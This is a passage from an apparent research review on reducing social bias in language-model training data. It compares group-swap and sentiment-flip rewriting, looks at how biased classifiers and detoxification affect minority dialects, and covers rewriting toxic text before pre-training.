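The edited data weakened the link between jobs and gender, as the last column shows, and it did so in the two smaller models as well. It also made the models mention women more often for every kind of job. That brought the "male" jobs close to an even split but pushed the "female" ones further from it than unedited text did. Görge and colleagues attribute this overcorrection partly to swapping in only one direction, since the model saw new examples of women in men's roles but none of men in women's. A two-way swap like the one Lu and colleagues used would supply both. (The deleted stereotypes may have contributed to these results too, because the team did not test the swaps separately.)

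### Which kinds of bias each edit can reach

The table shows how each edit would change some common patterns in training text if every rewrite worked and the swaps went in all directions.

| Pattern in the training text | Group swap | Sentiment flip |
|---|---|---|
| Women are nurses and men are mechanics | Evens out the jobs | No effect |
| The text mentions men far more often than women | Evens out the mentions | No effect |
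| The text is harsher about group A than about group B | Makes it equally harsh about both | Makes it less harsh about both, but can leave a gap |
| The text is harsh about every group | No effect | Makes it less harsh |
| The text reports what others did to a group | Names the wrong victims | Denies the harm |

The swap covers more kinds of bias because it doesn't depend on sentiment. It can break up a stereotype that contains no negative word, and it doesn't need a classifier to decide which sentences are bad. But it does not reduce the total amount of negative text. The results of the 2025 study are consistent with this. In a test of toxic completions, the careful edits scored slightly better than unedited text for the largest of the three models and slightly worse for the other two, even though the pipeline had also deleted thousands of stereotypes.

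Flipping the sentiment is therefore the right tool for a model that is hostile to people in general. It also works better for groups that have no natural counterpart. In "The Muslim was rude to the other worshippers at the mosque", changing "Muslim" to "Hindu" leaves a Hindu worshipping at a mosque, while changing "rude" to "kind" gives an ordinary sentence. Flipping the sentiment doesn't help with "The nurse said she would be late", which has hardly any sentiment to change, whereas swapping the group only requires changing "she" to "he".

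Swapping the group requires a list of equivalent words or a trained perturber, while flipping the sentiment requires a sentiment classifier and a rewriting system. Word lists can introduce errors. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) includes a biography in which a woman's Bachelor of Science degree became a man's "Spinster of Science". Gupta and colleagues' list pairs "feminism" with "masculism", which would make most histories of feminism nonsensical. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to rephrase swapped sentences with more context so that they sound more natural.

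Better wording does not help when a fact applies to only one group, so researchers usually leave such cases out. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in emergency medicine, swaps the patient's gender but excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, build the same distinction into training. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it should not, they trained the model to answer both versions equally well, as judged by a reward model (a program that scores answers). The reward model was also biased, giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male. The researchers therefore swapped the group words in one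 answer and scored both answers under the same prompt. Their training reduced the differences between groups without lowering overall quality, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning widened them. The model still adapted its answers when race or gender mattered.

A developer could use both edits on the same corpus. In the earlier example, 30% of the sentences about group A and 10% of those about group B were negative. Flipping half the negative sentences and then adding a group-swapped copy of everything would leave both groups at 10%. This would raise the overall sentiment and close the gap, and neither edit alone would do both. Görge and colleagues came closest to this combination, but they deleted stereotyped sentences instead of rewriting them and did not measure the sentiment of their models' output.

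## Flipping the label and keeping the group word in hate-speech and sexism detection

Text classifiers allow a better-controlled test of the sentiment flip than generators, because every example has a label and every prediction is right or wrong. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to make the edit by hand. Each editor received a film review and had to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and change nothing else. In one review, for example, one of the worst scenes in any sports film became one of the wildest, and the rating went from 3 stars to 8.

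The researchers trained classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, their edited versions, or both. The table compares BERT with a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight.

| Training reviews | Simple model, original reviews | Simple model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Edited versions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
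| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| Twice as many originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The simple model, when trained only on original reviews, did no better than chance on edited ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. An editor who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one leaves "horror" in place, so the word occurs equally often under both labels in the combined data and no longer predicts sentiment. BERT had much less of this problem even without the edited reviews, perhaps because it had been pretrained on so much other text.

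A model trained on edited reviews has an advantage on edited test reviews, so other kinds of text make a fairer test. BERT trained on both edited and unedited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% for BERT trained on the same number of unedited reviews. It also gained about four points each on tweets and Yelp reviews. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, however, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples was no better than adding a similar amount of ordinary data.

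Even careful human edits leave traces, and BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. This does little harm here because the editors flipped labels in both directions, so signs of editing do not reveal a review's label. But in the poetry study every rewrite was a right answer, so a model could find right answers by detecting rewrites.

### Why incidental words lose their weight

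Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, account for the result with a small linear model. Let *x*₁ be the opinion in a review, *x*₂ its genre and *y* its label. Opinion determines the label, and some common cause influences both opinion and genre. If a classifier could measure opinion perfectly, regression would give genre no weight. But classifiers misread opinions, for instance by missing sarcasm, and genre then helps to fill in what they missed. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, including the variance of the measurement error, the fitted equation changes from

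*y* = 1.0 *x*₁ + 0 *x*₂

to

*y* = 0.6 *x*₁ + 0.2 *x*₂

After editing, each review exists with both opinions whatever its genre, so opinion and genre are no longer linked. The weight on genre returns to zero even if the classifier still misclassifies opinions. The same applies when *x*₂ is the name of a group, because a classifier that recognises hatred poorly will rely on the names that often appear near it.

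The researchers also consider the reverse case, in which the writer's opinion causes the words and the editor imagines what the same writer would have written with the opposite opinion. Editing removes the link here too.

If this account is right, the words that editors change should matter more on unfamiliar text than the words they leave alone. Replacing the changed words with random ones lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the changed words were replaced and by 13.6 when the other words were.

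### When editors change the group's name

An editor can make a review positive without deleting the word "horror", but the quickest way to make a sexist sentence harmless is often to remove the group. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) give the example of an editor who changed "Females" to "AI" in a sentence saying that females should not commentate on sport. They found that 79% of the edits to sexist sentences changed a gender word. In hate-speech data, only 23% of edits changed an identity term, while 55% changed a word that expresses feeling. Edits that change the feeling word and keep the group word are the closest thing in these datasets to the sentiment flip.

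A follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), tested classifiers on hateful and harmless texts that mention women or other groups. Half of the tests used tweets, and the other half used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases with many harmless uses of identity terms. The figures are for BERT, before the arrow when trained on original data and after it when trained on the same amount of partly edited data.

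| Test | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four tests, training on the edited data made the classifier flag more harmless texts and miss fewer harmful ones. Part of the change is therefore that the classifier became more likely to flag any text that mentions a group. This explains nearly all of the change for sexism on HateCheck, where false alarms rose by 17 points and misses fell by 16.

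On HateCheck, the hate-speech classifier improved on both counts. It newly got sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" right, and Sen and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the many edits to emotion words. The hate-speech editors had also made hateful text harmless and harmless text hateful, whereas the sexism data contained only edits from sexist to harmless. The HateCheck result is encouraging for the sentiment flip, although the same classifier flagged more harmless tweets than before.

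To compare types of edit directly, the researchers trained more models on data in which 20% of the texts were edited, either all with one type of edit or with an equal mix. The table shows the share of harmless texts that the models flagged among held-out texts from the same sources as the training data. The last row is for models trained only on original data.

| Edits in the training data | Hate speech, BERT | Hate speech, simple model | Sexism, BERT | Sexism, simple model |
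|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the group word | 8% | 15% | 29% | 35% |
| Leave the group word | 0% | 2% | 27% | 23% |
| Equal mix | 2% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| None | 0% | 10% | 21% | 24% |

Changing the group word gave the most false alarms in every column. Mixing the two kinds of edit gave fewer, but it improved on edits that kept the group word only for BERT on sexism. The differences for BERT are small, and the hate-speech figures are based on about 40 harmless texts, so 8% is three of them. On HateCheck, changing the group word again gave the most false alarms for both tasks. For hate speech, the mix reduced them without lowering overall performance.

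The classifier probably learns the few words that differ within each pair and ignores their context. In the sport example, only "Females" and "AI" differ between the two labels, so the classifier learns to treat "Females" as a sign of sexism, which is wrong for most sentences about women. If the editor had written that females should commentate on sport more often, the group word would have appeared under both labels, and the classifier could not have used it to tell them apart.

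*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that the same process can also discard useful words. If editors always reverse a label by changing the verb, a meaningful number such as "two" appears under both labels and looks as irrelevant as "horror". In the paper's simplified mathematical model, editing does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal. Its experiments on whether one sentence follows from another are consistent with this. A model trained on pairs that differed by an inserted phrase scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind but 67.8% on pairs that differed by a replaced word, where a model trained on ordinary data scored 75.2%. Adding more types of edit, with the amount of data fixed, improved accuracy on unfamiliar text.

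### Automatic edits

Hiring editors is expensive. Editing each film review costs 65 cents and takes about five minutes. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) tried sentiment transfer as a substitute. One of the methods they tested was Delete, Retrieve, Generate, which also produced the rewritten verses in the poetry study. The table gives BERT's accuracy on three kinds of unfamiliar text.

| Added to the original reviews | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
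|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| More original reviews | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Delete, Retrieve, Generate | 61.8% | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| Its 2019 successor | 77.2% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

The older method's rewrites were worse than no rewrites, probably because many of them failed. A failed rewrite is a negative review with a positive label, which teaches the classifier the opposite of what the developer intended.

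Newer systems rewrite more freely. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used versions of GPT-2 tuned on text of a single sentiment and required the output to contain the original's main content words. The results beat human edits on most tests with unfamiliar text. A developer could guarantee that the group's name stays in the text by adding it to the required words.

Hateful text is harder to edit than film reviews. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, checked samples of ChatGPT's edits and found that 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits failed to change the label. The 42% covers edits in both directions, not only those meant to make hateful text harmless. Some of the successful edits were good sentiment flips, such as one that turned a complaint about female engineering teachers into a statement of no preference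 between female and male ones. Human edits still gave the best hate-speech classifier on unfamiliar text, while a mix of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism.

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break a text into short subject-verb-object statements. Several classifiers vote on which words decide the label. The language model then rewrites the statements containing those words, keeps those with words that may be misleading clues, and assembles a new text. With this data, BERT's accuracy on the human-edited film reviews rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. The starting figure is suspiciously low, since BERT scored at least 82% on edited reviews in the 2019 study without any edited training data.

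CoBA also reduced gender bias. On two tests of how often BERT scores a stereotyped sentence above an alternative, where 50% is ideal, the results fell from 58.6% to 51.4% and from 59.7% to 52.0%. But CoBA had swapped gender words as well as changing the sentiment, and swapping the gender words alone could produce that reduction. The only test on generated text involved rewriting informal sentences as formal ones, and Jin and colleagues left misleading associations in generated text to future work.

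In *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing*, Liu, Ma and Ling (2025) used the closest recent match to the sentiment flip. They had GPT-4o change the sentiment towards a person or thing named in a tweet while keeping the name, and edited the attached picture to match. The edit changes the attitude to a named target, so it is closer to regard than to the sentiment of the whole text. Leaving out these examples lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on one dataset and 1.1 on the other. The researchers did not measure whether errors differed between groups.

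Prompted language models now do well without such training. Wang and Song (2026) tested four in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. The models scored between 92% and 95% on the film-review pairs and above 95% on HateCheck. Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the sentences differed only in the group they named. Two models still missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their explanations often described these statements as mere personal dislike.

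### From classifiers to generators

A classifier learns a boundary between labels, while a generator learns how often things are said. For a group *g*, the two quantities are related by

P(negative | *g*) = P(*g* | negative) × P(negative) / P(*g*)

A classifier gets no information from a group's name if the name is equally common in negative and positive text. The equation then reduces to P(negative | *g*) = P(negative). Flipping every sentence, whether negative or positive, and keeping the original achieves this by making the text about every group 50% negative. That suits a classifier, which only sorts existing text, but a generator trained on the same data would write something negative half the time.

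A generator's developer could keep only one version of each pair, choosing the negative one 10% of the time. If all the rewrites worked, 10% of the text about each group would be negative. This would raise sentiment in the earlier example corpus as well as close the gap, but it would mean replacing some positive sentences with new negative ones about people. The classifier experiments can't show what share to choose or whether a generator would reproduce it, because they measure errors in sorting text, not what a model writes.

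A good sentiment classifier should ignore the group's name, but a generator needs it to write about the right people. The DeepMind study showed that a model's output becomes less relevant when the model treats different words too much alike.

Failed rewrites also affect classifiers and generators differently. If a negative sentence is left unchanged but labelled positive, a classifier trains on a wrong label. Ordinary language-model training uses no labels, so a failed rewrite mostly preserves the existing association. But a generator learns to produce every word of its training text, including the rewriting system's clumsy grammar and repeated phrases. If that system keeps adding "sweet" to verses about women, a classifier may rely too heavily on the word, while a generator will start describing women as sweet.

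The advice to keep the group word does apply to text generation. Changing "Females" to "AI" gives a generator no new example of what else to write after "Females", just as it gives a classifier no harmless sentence about women. The false-alarm results also apply directly to the program that selects sentences for rewriting.

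## When the classifier scores the group's name as negative

A classifier that scores a group's name as negative distorts sentiment style transfer when it selects sentences to rewrite and, if the developer reuses it, again when it grades the results. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, measured how common this mistake is. They built 8,640 short sentences from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". Matching sentences differed only in the person's gender or in whether the first name was associated with African Americans or European Americans. They added the sentences to a competition on scoring emotion in tweets and didn't tell the 50 teams the sentences' purpose until after it ended.

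The teams made 219 submissions, of which 36 rated how positive each sentence was. Most gave consistently different scores to otherwise identical sentences.

| Comparison | Submissions more positive about the first | More positive about the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| African American and European American names | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The other submissions rated single emotions. Most of them found more anger, fear and sadness in sentences with African American names, and less joy.

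The differences in score were usually small, averaging under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest for a single pair was 0.34. A shift of 0.03 changes the classification only of sentences within 0.03 of the cutoff, so a typical system would wrongly flag few extra sentences. A shift of 0.34 could make a neutral sentence look negative. Most of the systems that treated the groups alike did poorly on ordinary tweets, so choosing an accurate system does not solve the problem.

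A developer can't assume that a new classifier has the same bias as an older one. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) found pre-trained models much less biased than an older type of classifier, but with different patterns of bias. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave the 2018 sentences to four small language models and asked how intense each emotion was. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings to people with European American names, while Phi-3.5 gave slightly higher ones to people with African American names.

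### How detoxification damaged text by and about minorities

The best evidence of what a biased classifier does to a text generator comes from detoxification, which trains or steers a model to write less abusive text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on a medium-sized GPT-2:

- further training on comments labelled non-toxic;
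- steering, in which a toxicity classifier adjusts the model's hidden states as it writes;
- blending the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text;
- filtering, in which the model writes ten continuations and a classifier picks the least toxic.

All four relied on the same collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

The researchers then measured perplexity (lower is better) on three sets of non-toxic tweets: tweets in what they call White-aligned English, equivalents of those tweets in African American English, and tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The table leaves out filtering, which does not change the model itself.

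| Non-toxic tweets | Original GPT-2 | Further training | Steering | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 62 | 156 (× 2.5) | 133 (× 2.1) | 95 (× 1.5) |
| African American English | 193 | 540 (× 2.8) | 425 (× 2.2) | 328 (× 1.7) |
| Minority identity mentions | 129 | 425 (× 3.3) | 555 (× 4.3) | 384 (× 3.0) |

Perplexity rose everywhere, partly because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets. It clearly rose more on tweets with identity mentions. For African American English, it rose by only a slightly larger factor than for White-aligned English, so most of that gap existed before detoxification. But stronger detoxification widened the gap. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of the blending method, perplexity on African American English went from 3.1 to 384.5 times the figure for White-aligned English.

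Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 half-tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English as prompts. They found the detoxified text less toxic but usually less fluent. The models did worse on fluency, style and staying on topic when the prompt was in African American English. For example, one prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The steered model continued the White-aligned version with "in order to get him to leave me alone", but its continuation of the African American English version went off topic, mentioning heaven and Michigan. The crowdworkers did not judge prompts with identity mentions, so perplexity is the only evidence for those.

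Xu and colleagues trace the damage to faults in the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Words for minority groups also appear disproportionately often in comments labelled toxic, because so much real abuse targets those groups. Further training on the "non-toxic" comments therefore exposes the model to less of the dialect and fewer mentions of the groups, while the other methods steer it away from both. The researchers relied on earlier studies for evidence of these faults and did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, but their explanation fits the decline across quite different methods. They expect attempts to control sentiment to cause the same damage, citing the 2018 competition.

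In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar scoring error. They trained a model on the 22% of a web corpus that a toxicity classifier rated safest. Of the model's continuations that the same classifier still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification, human raters considered most of the text scored most toxic to be harmless.

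### How the same error passes through a sentiment flip

In the earlier corpus, 300 of the 1,000 sentences about group A are negative, as are 100 of the 1,000 about group B. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the negative sentences about either group, but also flags 10% of the harmless sentences about A and 2% of those about B. It then sends 340 sentences about A and 108 about B for rewriting. Suppose also that the system retries each sentence until the classifier accepts the rewrite, but human readers would consider the rewrite successful for only 60% of the truly negative sentences.

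| Share of negative sentences | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, before | 34% | 10.8% | 23.2 points |
| Classifier, after | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Human readers, before | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Human readers, after | 13.8% | 4.6% | 9.2 points |

By the classifier's scores, the editing succeeded completely, because the system kept only rewrites that passed the classifier. The editing did help, but 138 negative sentences about A remain. The system also rewrote 70 harmless sentences about A and only 18 about B, so it removed more of the ordinary text about A. If the classifier scores A's name as negative, the easiest way to get a harmless sentence to pass is to drop the name. The same thing happens when the rewriting method deletes the name as an attribute marker.

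Dialect poses a similar risk. If the classifier scores African American English as negative, the system will rewrite harmless sentences in that dialect, and a rewriter trained mostly on standard English will probably turn them into standard English. The dialect is already scarce, making up only 0.07% of documents in the corpus that Welbl and colleagues used. The detoxification studies did not test rewriting, so it is unknown how much of the dialect would be lost.

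The poetry study used one classifier throughout, and its test was unlikely to reveal such a bias. If the 104 test verses mention groups as often as the rest of the collection that Sheng and Uthus used, only two or three of them name a group. The overall accuracy therefore depends very little on these verses, which matter most for bias.

### Ways to check the classifier

A developer can swap group names in a sample of the corpus and see whether the scores change. If they do, the developer can hide the name before scoring, though this doesn't address bias against a dialect. Sheng and colleagues hid names from human annotators by replacing each group's name with "XYZ".

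An opinion-word count like the one Huang and colleagues used avoids the problem with names, but it is less accurate, and a word such as "apartheid" can still skew it. VADER, a popular rule-based scorer, correlated at 0.74 with the human sentiment labels in the study by Sheng and colleagues.

Using a second classifier at least separates evaluation from selection. Welbl and colleagues filtered their models' output with one toxicity classifier and scored it with another. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of online discussions about social groups, provides scores from three differently designed sentiment programs and suggests treating disagreement between them as a sign that a text is hard to interpret. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because classifiers can make the same mistakes. In the hate-speech test by Wang and Song, all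 four language models were wrong on the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models classified as hate speech, contrary to the test's labels.

Human raters can overturn an automatic result. Welbl and colleagues prompted their filtered model with tweets in African American English and White-aligned English, and had it write 25 continuations for each tweet. The classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters found very little toxicity in the continuations for either dialect, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error. But raters who don't know a dialect can repeat the mistake that made the toxicity labels unreliable,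 so some of them should know it well.

An alternative to scoring sentiment is scoring regard, which directly measures how a text portrays the group. In most of the comparisons by Sheng and colleagues, the gap between groups in negative text was larger when the text was scored for regard than for sentiment, so sentiment may understate the bias. Their regard classifier was right about 78% of the time, but it was trained on only 212 sentences and tested on 30. The classifier would also need to be tested for bias against group names.

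Perplexity is a poor check on a system that filters its output. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token (a word or part of a word) on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε) / *n*

A filter that rejected nine in ten texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text about an actress by at most 0.023, so the loss would hardly change even though few texts about actresses remained in the output.

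### When objectives and evaluators disagree

Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied the rewriting of finished text and kept the model that selects rewrites separate from those that grade them. The texts were short persuasive messages about climate and energy that language models had written for men or women, or for different age groups. The aim was to reduce differences in style between messages that were otherwise meant to match. One measure was an index computed from the wording:

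index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × imperatives

The other was the average of four ratings from 0 to 3, in which a language model scored how much two messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, pressure to act and warmth.

All three editing methods meant to reduce the gap in the index did so, but they also made the messages differ more, as measured by all three rating models. The table covers the 660 pairs of messages for men and women, whose average gap in the index was 0.727 before editing.

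| Editing method | Gap in the index | Change in DeepSeek's rating | Change in Gemma's rating | Change in Olmo's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions by rule | 0.309 | +0.115 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| All rewrites by a language model | 0.565 | +0.104 | +0.090 | +0.103 |
| Only rewrites that passed checks | 0.504 | +0.035 | +0.033 | +0.046 |

The method with the best index score thus got the worst ratings from DeepSeek. The index and the ratings conflicted in the same way for the age groups.

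In a separate experiment, the system kept the original message unless DeepSeek approved the rewrite, so DeepSeek's own ratings were bound to improve. For gender, Gemma's average rating fell by only 0.010, which could be chance, while Olmo's fell by 0.028. For one approved rewrite in a related test, DeepSeek's rating of the difference fell by 1.25 points, but Gemma's overall rating rose by a full point. Another approved rewrite passed the automatic checks on similarity to the original even though it changed an appeal to young women into an appeal to senior women.

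Gemma and Olmo gave identical ratings to 25% to 69% of pairs, depending on the question, with the least agreement on certainty and the most on differences in content. Olmo's average ratings were higher on every question, by up to 0.78, far more than any improvement from editing. A comparison of ratings before and after editing therefore needs the same evaluator for both. It is also unclear which evaluator to trust, because their ratings and DeepSeek's were never checked against a panel of readers. A single human annotator rated 160 pairs, and those ratings correlated only weakly with DeepSeek's and Gemma's (0.21 to 0.35).

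### What an accurate sentiment score misses

Even a perfect sentiment classifier would not score a flattering stereotype as negative. Islam also counted certain types of words in the original messages. Messages for men used more language of certainty and those for women used warmer language, which fits the stereotype of confident men and caring women. Messages were also warmer for the older audience in all six comparisons between age groups. This evidence is indirect, because the messages address these groups rather than describe them. A sentiment flip could even add to such language by replacing criticism of women with praise for their warmth.

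Some associations are covert and appear when a text sounds like a group's speech, even if it never names the group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had language models rate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch used across several ethnic groups, against standard Dutch on six attributes. Most models gave stereotyped ratings, especially on social class, where the ratings of the two varieties differed by more than 40 points on average. Qwen3-30B leaned against the stereotypes on five of the six attributes.

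A test that changes only names can miss this kind of bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling that a user was Black or white, across three tasks and three models. Names made little difference on average, while dialect and explicit statements of race often did. The sentiment flip can miss it too, because a polite sentence in Straattaal that names nobody contains no demographic mention and no negative language.

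## Rewriting toxic text with a language model before pre-training

In the recent method most similar to the sentiment flip, a large language model rewrites the toxic sentences in a corpus, and developers train a new model on the result. "Toxic" usually means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it could drive someone out of a conversation. Toxicity overlaps with negative sentiment, but "Her grandmother died in the camps" is negative without being toxic, while "Girls are adorable when they try to do maths" insults girls in cheerful words. A sentiment flip changes what a sentence claims about a group, whereas detoxification should remove the abuse and keep the meaning.

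Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this kind of rewriting in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Such experiments are rare because pre-training even BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers used a BERT-like model that trains in just over 30 hours on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Its corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but classifiers still flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged sentences and found that the vast majority contained slurs or very aggressive language.

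### Six versions of one corpus

The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to rewrite the flagged sentences. They prompted it to make each one neither toxic nor hateful "without changing its meaning", and discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it could not clean up. They made a second version of the corpus by deleting all the flagged sentences, and a third, as a control, by deleting the same number of harmless ones.

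Three more versions tested the group swap. The first added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. The second was a control that added the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. For the third, the researchers used Qian and colleagues' perturber to change someone's gender or race in 85% of the passages. They left out age because the perturber made more mistakes with it.

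| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the toxic sentences | Falls a little | Rises slightly |
| Delete the toxic sentences | Falls clearly | Falls slightly |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Falls less than with toxic sentences deleted | Falls by the same amount |
| Add gender-swapped copies | Falls clearly | Lags at first, ends near the original |
| Add random duplicates | Falls a little | Lags in the same way |
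| Change gender or race with the perturber | Falls more than with swapped copies | Rises slightly |

The two controls are the best part of the design. They show that the change in corpus size doesn't fully explain the effects of deleting toxic text or adding swapped copies. The comparison between rewriting and swapping is less fair, because the perturber changed most of the corpus and Llama changed only about one sentence in thirty.

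The bias score averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and the performance score averages three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Like the stereotype tests in the group-swap studies, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more probable than its alternative (for example, that the people of a country are lazy rather than diligent), and 50% is ideal. Neither test measures bias in text that a model has written, and a model trained to fill in missing words is poorly suited to writing text. Trhlik and colleagues say that text-generating models need their own low-compute stand-in.

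The paper describes the results in words and curves but gives no table of scores, so it is hard to say how large "a little" is. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the gender-swap run with different random seeds and got similar curves, but they report no repeats of the toxicity runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. It compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds, and found a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. If Trhlik and colleagues' smaller model varies as much, two single runs could differ by up to about two points on the combined score by chance, which could account for the whole of the small fall after rewriting.

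### Why the rewriting did so little

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. They did not test this, and Llama wrote only about 3% of the sentences. Its rewrites would have to be almost as stereotyped as the sentences they replaced to cancel the benefit of removing the abuse.

Some evidence suggests that a rewriter need not impose a uniform style. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to detoxify 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. They measured how many two-word sequences random pairs of texts had in common. The overlap was 0.0037 before rewriting and 0.0038 after, compared with 0.012 for conversations that Gemini invented from scratch, so the rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals. The rewriter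 could still have introduced bias, since varied texts can share a stereotype.

A likelier explanation is that the rewriter did as it was told. Jiang and colleagues define the task formally. Given a text *x*, the rewriter should produce a text *y* for which

h(*y*) = 1, with Δ(*x*, *y*) as small as possible

Here h is a test that the new text must pass, such as not being toxic, and Δ is the distance between the original text and the new one. If Δ measures difference in meaning, the ideal rewrite of an abusive generalisation about a group is the same generalisation in civil language. Training on such rewrites exposes a model to fewer slurs, but the model can still learn the same association between the group and the trait. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure such associations, so their scores would probably change little.

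*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a few randomly chosen outputs from its own rewriting system. In one, the speaker describes feeling uneasy whenever a black man enters their bookshop. The language is polite but still links black men with danger.

If this explanation is right, the disappointing result is weaker evidence against the sentiment flip than it seems. A flip would make the speaker glad to see the customer, which changes the association. Trhlik and colleagues could have tested this by giving Llama a second prompt that asked for a favourable statement about the same group.

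The slight gain in performance may also have made the rewriting less effective at reducing bias. Across nine models of this small type, performance and bias had a correlation of 0.83, presumably because a model has to learn some language before it can recognise a stereotype. A model that learns slightly more from the corpus may also pick up more of the bias in the 97% of sentences that Llama did not rewrite.

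### What models write after training on rewritten text

Shao and colleagues did test generated text, but they fine-tuned existing models instead of pre-training new ones. They took a collection of hateful statements about social groups and used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite each statement in three steps.

First, a prompt asks for a non-toxic version with the same meaning. Second, as the rewriter chooses each token, the system compares its probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the hateful statements. It picks out the tokens that the hateful model favours most strongly relative to the rewriter, and lowers the rewriter's score for each of them:

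new score = rewriter's score − α × |hateful model's score|

The factor α depends on the distance δ between the two models' probabilities:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. It also sets how many tokens the system penalises, so the rewriter faces few restrictions where the hateful model would produce similar text. Third, the system produces 18 versions of each text and keeps the one with the highest average of two scores, one for non-toxicity and one for similarity to the original.

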